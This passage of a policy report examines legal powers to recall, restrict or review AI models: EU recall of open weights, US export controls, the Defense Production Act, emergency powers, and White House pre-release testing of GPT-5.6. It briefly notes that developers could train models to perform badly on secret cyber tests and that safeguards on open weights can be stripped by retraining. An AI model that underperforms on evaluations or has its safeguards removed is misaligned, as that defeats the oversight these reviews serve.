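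- warn the businesses it knows are using the model
- publish a safer version and stop supporting the old one

The provider might not be able to cancel existing users' permission to run the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software and has no clause for revoking that permission.

A recall of this kind would leave many copies running. But under the Act's definition for AI systems, a recall only has to aim to return or disable them. If a court applied that definition here, a provider that had done everything on the list would probably have complied. Fining it for failing to do the impossible would be hard to reconcile with proportionality.

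Hosting sites are harder to compel, because Article 93 applies to providers. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how authorities send removal orders to online platforms, but the power to issue those orders has to come from another law. The Commission would probably rely on the site's cooperation, at least at first. If the provider asked for removal, most large sites would have little reason to refuse.

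The Commission has even less power over people who already have copies. The Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to make a hobbyist delete a file. It also couldn't easily act against someone who removes the safeguards and uploads the result. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is more than 10²⁵, and removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. A company that sells a chatbot built on the recalled model is easier to act against, because national authorities can treat the chatbot as an AI system.

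### Hosting sites, cloud companies and business users

Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, also says the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

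Sites such as Hugging Face are the most obvious place to control published weights. A US exception for weights, modelled on the one for gun files, would help because gun files stay under the Regulations even after someone has posted them. Every American site that offered the weights to foreign users would then need its own licence.

Removing the files would deter casual users, but not anyone who knows how to share large files. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released a model by posting a link for BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central site to shut down. Hosting sites could search for a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but compressing or slightly retraining the model changes the fingerprint.

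Cloud companies have more control over heavy use. They know who pays and can close an account. But running a single copy takes little equipment by their standards. Eight Nvidia H100 chips have enough memory for the 500-gigabyte model and provide only about 1% of the computing power at which the new BIS rule on remote access starts to apply. A smaller model with 30 billion weights can fit in 15 gigabytes and run on a good gaming computer, with no cloud company involved. Identity checks would be more effective against an attacker who wants to run thousands of copies at once, though that attacker could still look for a careless provider abroad.

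Business users are the easiest to control. A bank or hospital is unlikely to keep using a banned model secretly, because it has auditors and insurers and could lose its licence. A ban on commercial use could therefore remove a model from most ordinary products within weeks. But the ban would mostly affect people who were never going to misuse the model.

These measures would hardly slow a determined and fairly skilled user who already has the weights. Someone who needs to find a copy, rent hardware and remove the safeguards without help might lose days or give up, and probably many more people are in that position. Delay has some value if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

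Restrictions also have drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. A later Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. An American licence requirement wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory publishing from Hangzhou, and its files would be hard to keep out of the United States because they, too, could be copied.

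Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but would require developers to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Such a duty is most useful before publication, and some safeguards are harder to undo than others. Anyone with the weights can delete a filter or train the model to stop refusing. If the developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data, an attacker has to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes more knowledge and effort. The omission also carries over to every copy, including those regulators never find.

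## US emergency and defence production powers

Export controls apply to exports and foreign users, so a president who wanted to keep a new model from Americans too would need a different law. Several old statutes give the president unusual power over private companies in wars and emergencies. Congress wrote none of them for AI, and none clearly lets a president forbid an American company to release a model to Americans.

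| Law | What triggers it | Longest prison term | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president considers an order necessary for national defence | 1 year | Only on a broad, untested reading |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The government needs information to administer the Act | 1 year | No |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | 20 years | Possibly for foreign users; not for a purely American release |
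| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or emergency | 1 year, or 20 with intent to harm the country | In theory, by closing networks in wartime |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that a defence agency thinks dangerous to publish | 2 years | No, though it can keep a method secret |
| Atomic Energy Act | Information about nuclear weapons or materials | Life, with intent to harm the country | Only if the model reveals nuclear secrets |

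### Priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act's main powers of compulsion are in Title I, and six federal agencies use them on the president's behalf. A priority order requires a company to fill a government contract before its other orders. The allocation power lets the government decide who gets a material, service or facility.

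A priority order would be a clumsy way to stop a release. Suppose a developer serves its customers with 70,000 chips, and the Pentagon places an order that takes up 20,000 of them. The public would still get slower service from the other 50,000. To use up all 70,000, the government would have to pay about $1.2 billion a year, at $2 per chip per hour. Even then, the developer could rent more chips to serve the public.

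The Defense Production Act's allocation power looks more promising. It lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defence seems to require (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Read literally, those words would let the government allocate none of a model's service to the public, or allow a release only on safety conditions.

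The government has used allocation to stop sales. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred exports of masks and medical gloves without its approval, to keep them for American hospitals. The Institute for Law & AI seems to have missed this when it wrote in 2024 that allocation had gone unused since the Cold War. But masks were scarce, and each one sent abroad left one fewer at home, whereas one person's use of an AI model doesn't prevent the military from using it.

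Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs any other way would badly disrupt civilian supply. In the Defense Production Act, this condition applies to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, which is roughly what a ban on release would do. But a dangerous model isn't scarce, and the government's problem would be that too many people could get it. Its lawyers might argue that the condition doesn't cover a hosted model, because the model is a service and the condition mentions only materials, but they would be asking a court to approve something no president has tried.

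The condition would be easier to meet for advanced chips, which are scarce. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could allocate chips to companies that meet safety requirements, or order other companies to prioritize different work over frontier models. These measures would be more useful for slowing the next training run than for stopping a finished model, because a company can start offering a model to customers with a fraction of the chips used to train it.

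The Act's own penalty for a wilful violation is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a large developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days.

### The threat to compel supply from Anthropic

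In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic to gain wider use of its models, rather than to block them. On 24 February defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to allow its Claude models to be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the Act and use the software without the company's agreement.

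The legal dispute would have been over what counts as a new product. Under BIS's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same model on different terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell that version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government on this point.

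A demand to retrain Claude and remove its safeguards would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. In a similar dispute in 2016, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. But that case arose under a weaker law, and the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

On the Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to a New York Times report reposted by Currier (2026), so no court had to decide whether the Pentagon's broad reading of "upon such conditions" was correct. But a future administration that wanted stricter safeguards could use the same reading, because if the phrase lets the government remove a company's limits on use, it could also let the government add limits.

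Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the Act to "extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). The Act depends on that support because Congress has to keep renewing it.

### An Act that keeps expiring

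As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. A stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it from 30 September. Federal funding also runs out on 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress still had to pass either the annual spending bills or another stopgap. Congress may well extend the Act in the same bill, as it did in September, but it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

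If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the president would lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders and to demand information under section 705. Four sections have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them, section 708, lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that developers could use it to agree on a pause or a slower pace for larger training runs. The government couldn't use section 708 to force a developer to join, but the antitrust defence removes one reason to refuse.

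A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. Because the president declares national emergencies, the bill would add a step but would not rule out an order against an AI developer.

### Making developers report

Section 705 lets the government collect information by regulation, subpoena or other means. BIS normally uses it to survey industries that matter to defence. A typical survey, which BIS and the Pentagon announced in November 2026, will ask roughly 500 businesses what is holding back 3D printing in defence manufacturing (Newsroom America (2026)). BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

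In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report continuously on their training and how they protected it, who held the model weights and how they secured them, and the results of tests in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Commerce said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025.

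Republican critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considered that argument legally dubious when applied to reporting duties, though it conceded that open-ended reports in peacetime were unusual. No court settled the matter before Biden's order was repealed. The repeal left section 705 in place, so a later president could demand the same reports again while the Act is in force.

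A reporting requirement can't stop a release, because a developer could send the Commerce Department an alarming test result and publish the model the same day. But officials who had the result early could use another power, and they would have evidence to put before a judge. The department never published such evidence in the Fable case.

### Emergencies that come from abroad

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American economic sanctions. It lets the president block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury and Commerce departments usually issue the detailed rules.

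Declaring the emergency would be the easiest step. By the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 count, presidents had cited the Act in 65 of the 71 emergencies they had declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976, and courts rarely question whether an emergency exists. A president could also rely on an emergency already in force. Biden used a 2015 emergency about cyberattacks from abroad as the basis for rules requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers.

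The foreign-interest requirement is the main obstacle to a complete ban. If an American company sells a chatbot subscription to a bakery in Ohio, no foreign party is involved in the sale. The government might argue that the developer's foreign shareholders meet the requirement, since several large AI companies have them. But a shareholder owns part of a company, not the company's property, so a court would have to interpret "interest" very broadly to accept this.

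Courts have read it broadly before. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets because the money was meant to benefit people abroad. A developer would reply that an AI model serving Americans isn't held for the benefit of anyone abroad. That seems the better argument, though the case shows that American ownership doesn't always protect property from these powers.

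The Act fits foreign users better than the export law that Commerce used in June 2026. The government wouldn't need to prove that a prompt from Toronto causes an "export". It would need only a transaction with a foreign person, such as a paid subscription. An order could also affect more users than it covers, as happened in June when Anthropic shut off access for everyone.

### The exemption for informational materials

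In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment after officials had used sanctions to stop Americans importing foreign books and magazines. The amendment, which Congress widened in 1994, bars the president from using the emergency economic powers to regulate or prohibit trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, whatever the format. The examples listed in the law include films, photographs, artworks and news feeds.

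In 2020 the Trump administration used the emergency powers to try to shut TikTok out of the United States. Federal judges in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., blocked the restrictions, largely because the exemption covers the videos and other informational material that TikTok carries. The judges rejected the government's argument that it was regulating business dealings rather than videos, because they looked at the effect the ban would have.

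A text chatbot has a good claim to the same treatment, but the Treasury's sanctions rules generally deny the exemption to material that isn't "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. A model writes its answers after the user has subscribed, so they could fall outside the exemption, whereas finished weights are already fully created. If courts accepted both the Treasury's rule and the idea that weights are information, the president could cut off foreigners' use of a hosted model but not the export of its weights, which nobody can undo.

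The government could argue that weights are a working tool, more like a machine than a publication. It could also argue that the exemption does not cover some material already under export control on national security grounds, but that argument became harder to make in November 2026, when BIS removed its only control list entry for weights.

### Closing networks and keeping secrets

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears as section 606 in the US Code, lets the president take over or close communications equipment. In a proclaimed war or national emergency, one part of it covers radio stations and any device that emits radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. Congress was concerned that enemy bombers would navigate by such signals. A server's chips emit at these frequencies, but aircraft don't use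 data centres to navigate. The Institute for Law & AI thought a president could conceivably use this part against AI computers but considered it unlikely.

Another part lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A court might accept that the cables connecting a data centre qualify. Closing them would cut off a model hosted there, but would not affect weights already held elsewhere. It would also cut off everything else on those cables, which would be highly disproportionate to the problem of one unsafe model.

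The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is much narrower. When a defence agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security, it can have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep the invention secret for renewable one-year periods. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received such an order for an encryption device. He protested, and the government withdrew it within months. A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Model weights are usually trade secrets, and an order covering a training method wouldn't necessarily stop a company from selling access to a model trained with it.

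Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never worked for the government. The government relied on this "born secret" rule against the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. If a model could produce a working nuclear weapon design, the government could ask a court to block the model's release. The developer might then be able to remove that knowledge and release the model without it. The Act doesn't cover AI research, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

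Mark and Scher propose it as a model for a new law that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research. They recall that physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding nuclear papers in 1940. One showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. This history supports secrecy when only a few teams can do the work. AI companies in the United States and China have thousands of researchers working on similar problems, so secrecy would probably delay rivals less. Congress would have to create the power, which would face a severe free-speech test.

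### From the steel mills to the tariffs

In April 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but it had found that power too slow to use. Congress let the power expire the following year.

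Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the president's power falls in between and depends on the circumstances. An order forbidding a purely American release, with no statute behind it, would start in that middle position at best. The president would have more power to act against foreigners. In 1981 the Court upheld orders about Iranian assets arising from the hostage crisis, relying partly on the emergency economic powers.

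The Supreme Court most recently limited those powers on 20 February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to put tariffs on them. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court treated regulating and taxing as separate powers, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

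The statute expressly lets the president "prohibit" foreign transactions, so a president who can't put a 10% charge on foreign subscriptions to a model may still be able to forbid them. The limit on charges would therefore help a developer fighting a ban less than it might hope.

Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political importance. Dorsey's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* notes that only two justices joined that part, so it isn't binding. The doctrine would still worry an administration that relied on the word "allocate" to set up a licensing system for every frontier model. Mark and Scher expect such a system to need new legislation because of the doctrine. An order against one model for a few weeks would be a smaller claim of power, and a court might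 judge it on the statute's ordinary meaning.

A court challenge can also succeed too late to matter. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but stays kept them in force until the Supreme Court's decision nearly nine months later (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### How the 2024 ranking has held up

The Institute for Law & AI put the Defense Production Act first in its 2024 ranking of existing powers, followed by export controls and then emergency powers. It thought the government was reasonably likely to use the Act again to oversee AI, but that hasn't happened. The reporting duty ended in 2025, and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic had nothing to do with oversight. The Institute also doubted that any administration would use Title I very aggressively, because recent ones had been so hesitant. The Pentagon's threat weakens that reason, though no order followed.

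Its forecast for export controls was much more accurate. It predicted new uses soon, and the January 2025 control on model weights and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic followed. So far, it has also been right that no president would use the Communications Act.

The Defense Production Act may have broader wording than export control law, but in June 2026 Commerce Department officials already knew how to send the export control letter. They needed neither a finding about scarcity nor a declared emergency to do so.

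## US government review before release without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026 the White House delayed the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 13 days without using any of these statutes. It asked OpenAI to limit the launch, and OpenAI agreed. About three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing power.

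### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial products.

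The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. It would let a developer:

- ask whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before general release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have the model from 1 September, two months before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which would have moved that date to 3 July. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes David Sacks calling the change a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

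The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause stops officials from treating that section as a source of licensing power, but another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore send Anthropic its export order ten days later without contradicting the text. A developer couldn't sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights against the government.

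Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone. An article in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit requirement with no plausible basis in statute. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) looked for such a basis a month before the order, found no law that clearly fitted, and recommended voluntary testing instead.

### The testing centre

The government already had an office for voluntary testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. CAISI can report that a model is dangerous, but it has no power to keep it off the market.

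The June order doesn't mention CAISI. It lets the NSA decide what it covers and has officials consult the Commerce Department through the director of CAISI's parent agency. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implement the order. CAISI could still test models, but outsiders would lose a source of evidence that doesn't come from the developers.

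### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

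Neither office can license or ban a product. But commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the export order, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, when the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. An approval requirement would let officials veto individual customers, not just know who they are. Axios adds that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not approval of each customer, which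 makes its account more likely.

OpenAI's own tests gave it little reason to hold the model back. Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks for an attack. It didn't build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The company acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model. It agreed to the limits because it thought cooperation was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

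CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

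The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have launched to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule in the order. But the statement is less convincing as an account of what happened, because the White House had asked for the restriction and OpenAI lifted it only after further tests and meetings. Altman later told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He didn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer.

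### Rules that only some companies have read

OpenAI executives complained at the launch that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the text to a larger group of companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to it.

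The White House didn't publish the framework, although the June order classifies only the cyber test and its threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, including whether developers may share their models with foreign governments.

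Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed sources briefed on the August meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order's cyber test. During the 30 days, the developer's model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and fewer employees would have access. Officials from several parts of the government would take part in the review.

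Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a nearly finished model gives better evidence of how the released version will behave, because later training can change a model's behaviour. But it leaves less time to fix serious problems before the planned launch, and a company that has announced a date will want to keep it.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, even though a check before release matters most for them. It also reportedly rules out any reading that would restrict these models after release.

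The government has good reason to keep the cyber test's questions secret, because developers could train their models to do badly on them and attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA. That doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the list of officials who take part, or any way to contest a decision. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the groups behind the letter came from both left and right, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A new company building its first frontier model would have to plan its launch without information that the largest companies have.

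### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to defend working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

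The accord at first contained no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for four of its goals. By 31 December each company must have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and must have hired an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

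A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The auditors have no power to stop a release. But a dated audit could give officials or a judge better evidence of a model's weaknesses than the government had in June, when it acted against Anthropic on a report from one of the company's business partners.

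### Why companies agree to voluntary limits

The order, the accord and the CAISI agreements contain no penalties for launching a model without review. The pressure to cooperate comes mainly from the June export order. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight, and the official responsible was now asking Altman about GPT-5.6. Developers also want to sell to federal agencies, which can refuse to buy.

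Classified information gives officials another advantage. A developer can count the computation it used to train a model, but it has to ask officials whether the model has crossed a secret threshold. If they say the model is too capable, the developer may have no way to check the claim or show that a rival's model would score the same.

The slowness of lawsuits also favours the government. OpenAI's limited launch lasted 13 days, and a lawsuit would hardly have begun by then. A company that expects to sell a model for only a few months before replacing it may lose less by accepting two weeks of tests than by arguing with the government, even if it would probably win.

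The threat of another export order is limited, though, because the order's legal basis is doubtful and a developer that can verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. The threat is even weaker against a developer about to publish its model's weights, and the framework doesn't cover such models.

### Informal licensing or quick cooperation

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. It says the export order implicitly threatened every later developer. Its author, Adam Conner, also argued for the "de facto licensing" label in October, so the two arguments are not independent. But the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which usually disagrees with his organisation about regulation, criticises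 the hidden rules on similar grounds.

Conner's greatest worry is favouritism. He imagines the government accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but rejecting the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner documents no real case, but such a decision would be hard to detect under unpublished rules.

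Favouritism could do the most harm in the choice of partners. In July CNBC reported that the government, not the developers, was deciding who could use certain new models. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the change affected the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. An organisation left off a list might have to defend its computers without tools that its competitors have.

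Supporters of informal review also have a reasonable case. Altman called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected OpenAI's next review to go more smoothly. Congress would need far longer to write a licensing law, and the law might be out of date when it took effect. OpenAI waited less than two weeks for its review, while a developer in China faces one with no fixed deadline.

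Ball and Frazier see a further benefit in testing two or three weeks before launch. If CAISI found that a model could attack hospitals or local governments, it could warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA could then use an existing response fund to help those hospitals and governments find and fix their weaknesses, provided its director judged that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently. The model could still come out on time, and the government wouldn't need the power to block its release.

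"Informal licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch. The government asked for a restriction, tested the model and had a say in who could use it, and OpenAI waited for a favourable answer. In some ways OpenAI had less protection than an applicant for a real licence, who can normally read the criteria, expect reasons for a refusal and appeal. It is less clear that the United States has a licensing system. The public evidence is mainly one export order, one request and the reports about partner lists, and the government's restrictions on both companies' new models ended within weeks. Of Altman's three conditions, only "quick" has much evidence behind it. Companies can't understand rules they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether officials apply them fairly.

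### The powers Congress could add

Congress could grant three powers that the president lacks: to make a developer submit a model for testing, to hold back its release to Americans, and to shut down a model already in use. The Remote Access Security Act would grant none of them over a purely American service, because it deals with remote access by foreigners.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would run the evaluation programme. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. Unlike the NSA's threshold, the bill's is public and easy to calculate. But a developer would only have to take part and hand over information,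 so it could still release a model after an alarming result.

The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would let the government block a frontier AI model, but only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026, after Politico had published the text. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

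Neither of the government's interventions in June 2026 would have been easy to justify under that test. Other companies' models could reproduce the flaw-finding that led to the order against Anthropic, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below its own critical level. Officials would have needed stronger evidence than they have made public. Going to court first needn't be slow, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without notice to the other side can last up to 14 days before it has to be extended, one day longer than OpenAI's limited launch. The word "imminent" is a harder problem, because a model might greatly increase the risk of a biological attack without anyone being able to show that a particular attack is near.

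Conner wants Congress to consider giving the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the decision. He describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August 2026, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Role of the courts |
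|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Classified cyber threshold | NSA director on coverage; the developer on taking part | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce's view of the national security risk | Commerce secretary | Narrow review after the order takes effect |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Must agree before the block |
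| Conner's proposal | Risk from a frontier model | Executive branch, for a limited time | Guaranteed access; Congress might also override |

Review before release will miss some dangers, and people may find new ways to misuse a model months after launch. A power to shut down a model would address these later problems. A law written for that purpose could cover American users explicitly, rather than as a side effect of an export order, and could set a time limit.

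Members of the House are also working on a broader law. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a definition that refers to the size of a model's "anticipated benefits and catastrophic risks". That wording would cover much more than hacking, but a judge would find such a balance harder to review than a fixed threshold.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, four weeks before the accord's deadline for internal controls. Bills that haven't passed by the time Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

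## Excluding models and developers on national security grounds

The US executive branch can exclude an AI developer in two ways without a new law from Congress. It can stop federal agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from using the developer's products. If the developer has ties to a foreign adversary, the government can also ban its products from the whole American market. The government used both powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It ordered federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's software in 2017, and banned its sale to other Americans in 2024.

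In 2026 the Pentagon used a purchasing exclusion against Anthropic. Market exclusion is the more likely threat to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Alibaba (maker of Qwen).

### Exclusion from government purchasing

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created an interagency council that can recommend excluding a supplier. The supplier normally gets 30 days to respond. The homeland security secretary, the defence secretary or the director of national intelligence can then issue an exclusion order, which stops new purchases, or a removal order, which requires agencies to remove what they already use. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months.

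The Act also lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases, under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. The Pentagon has its own, older power under section 3252 of title 10, which Congress passed because it feared attacks through global supply chains.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
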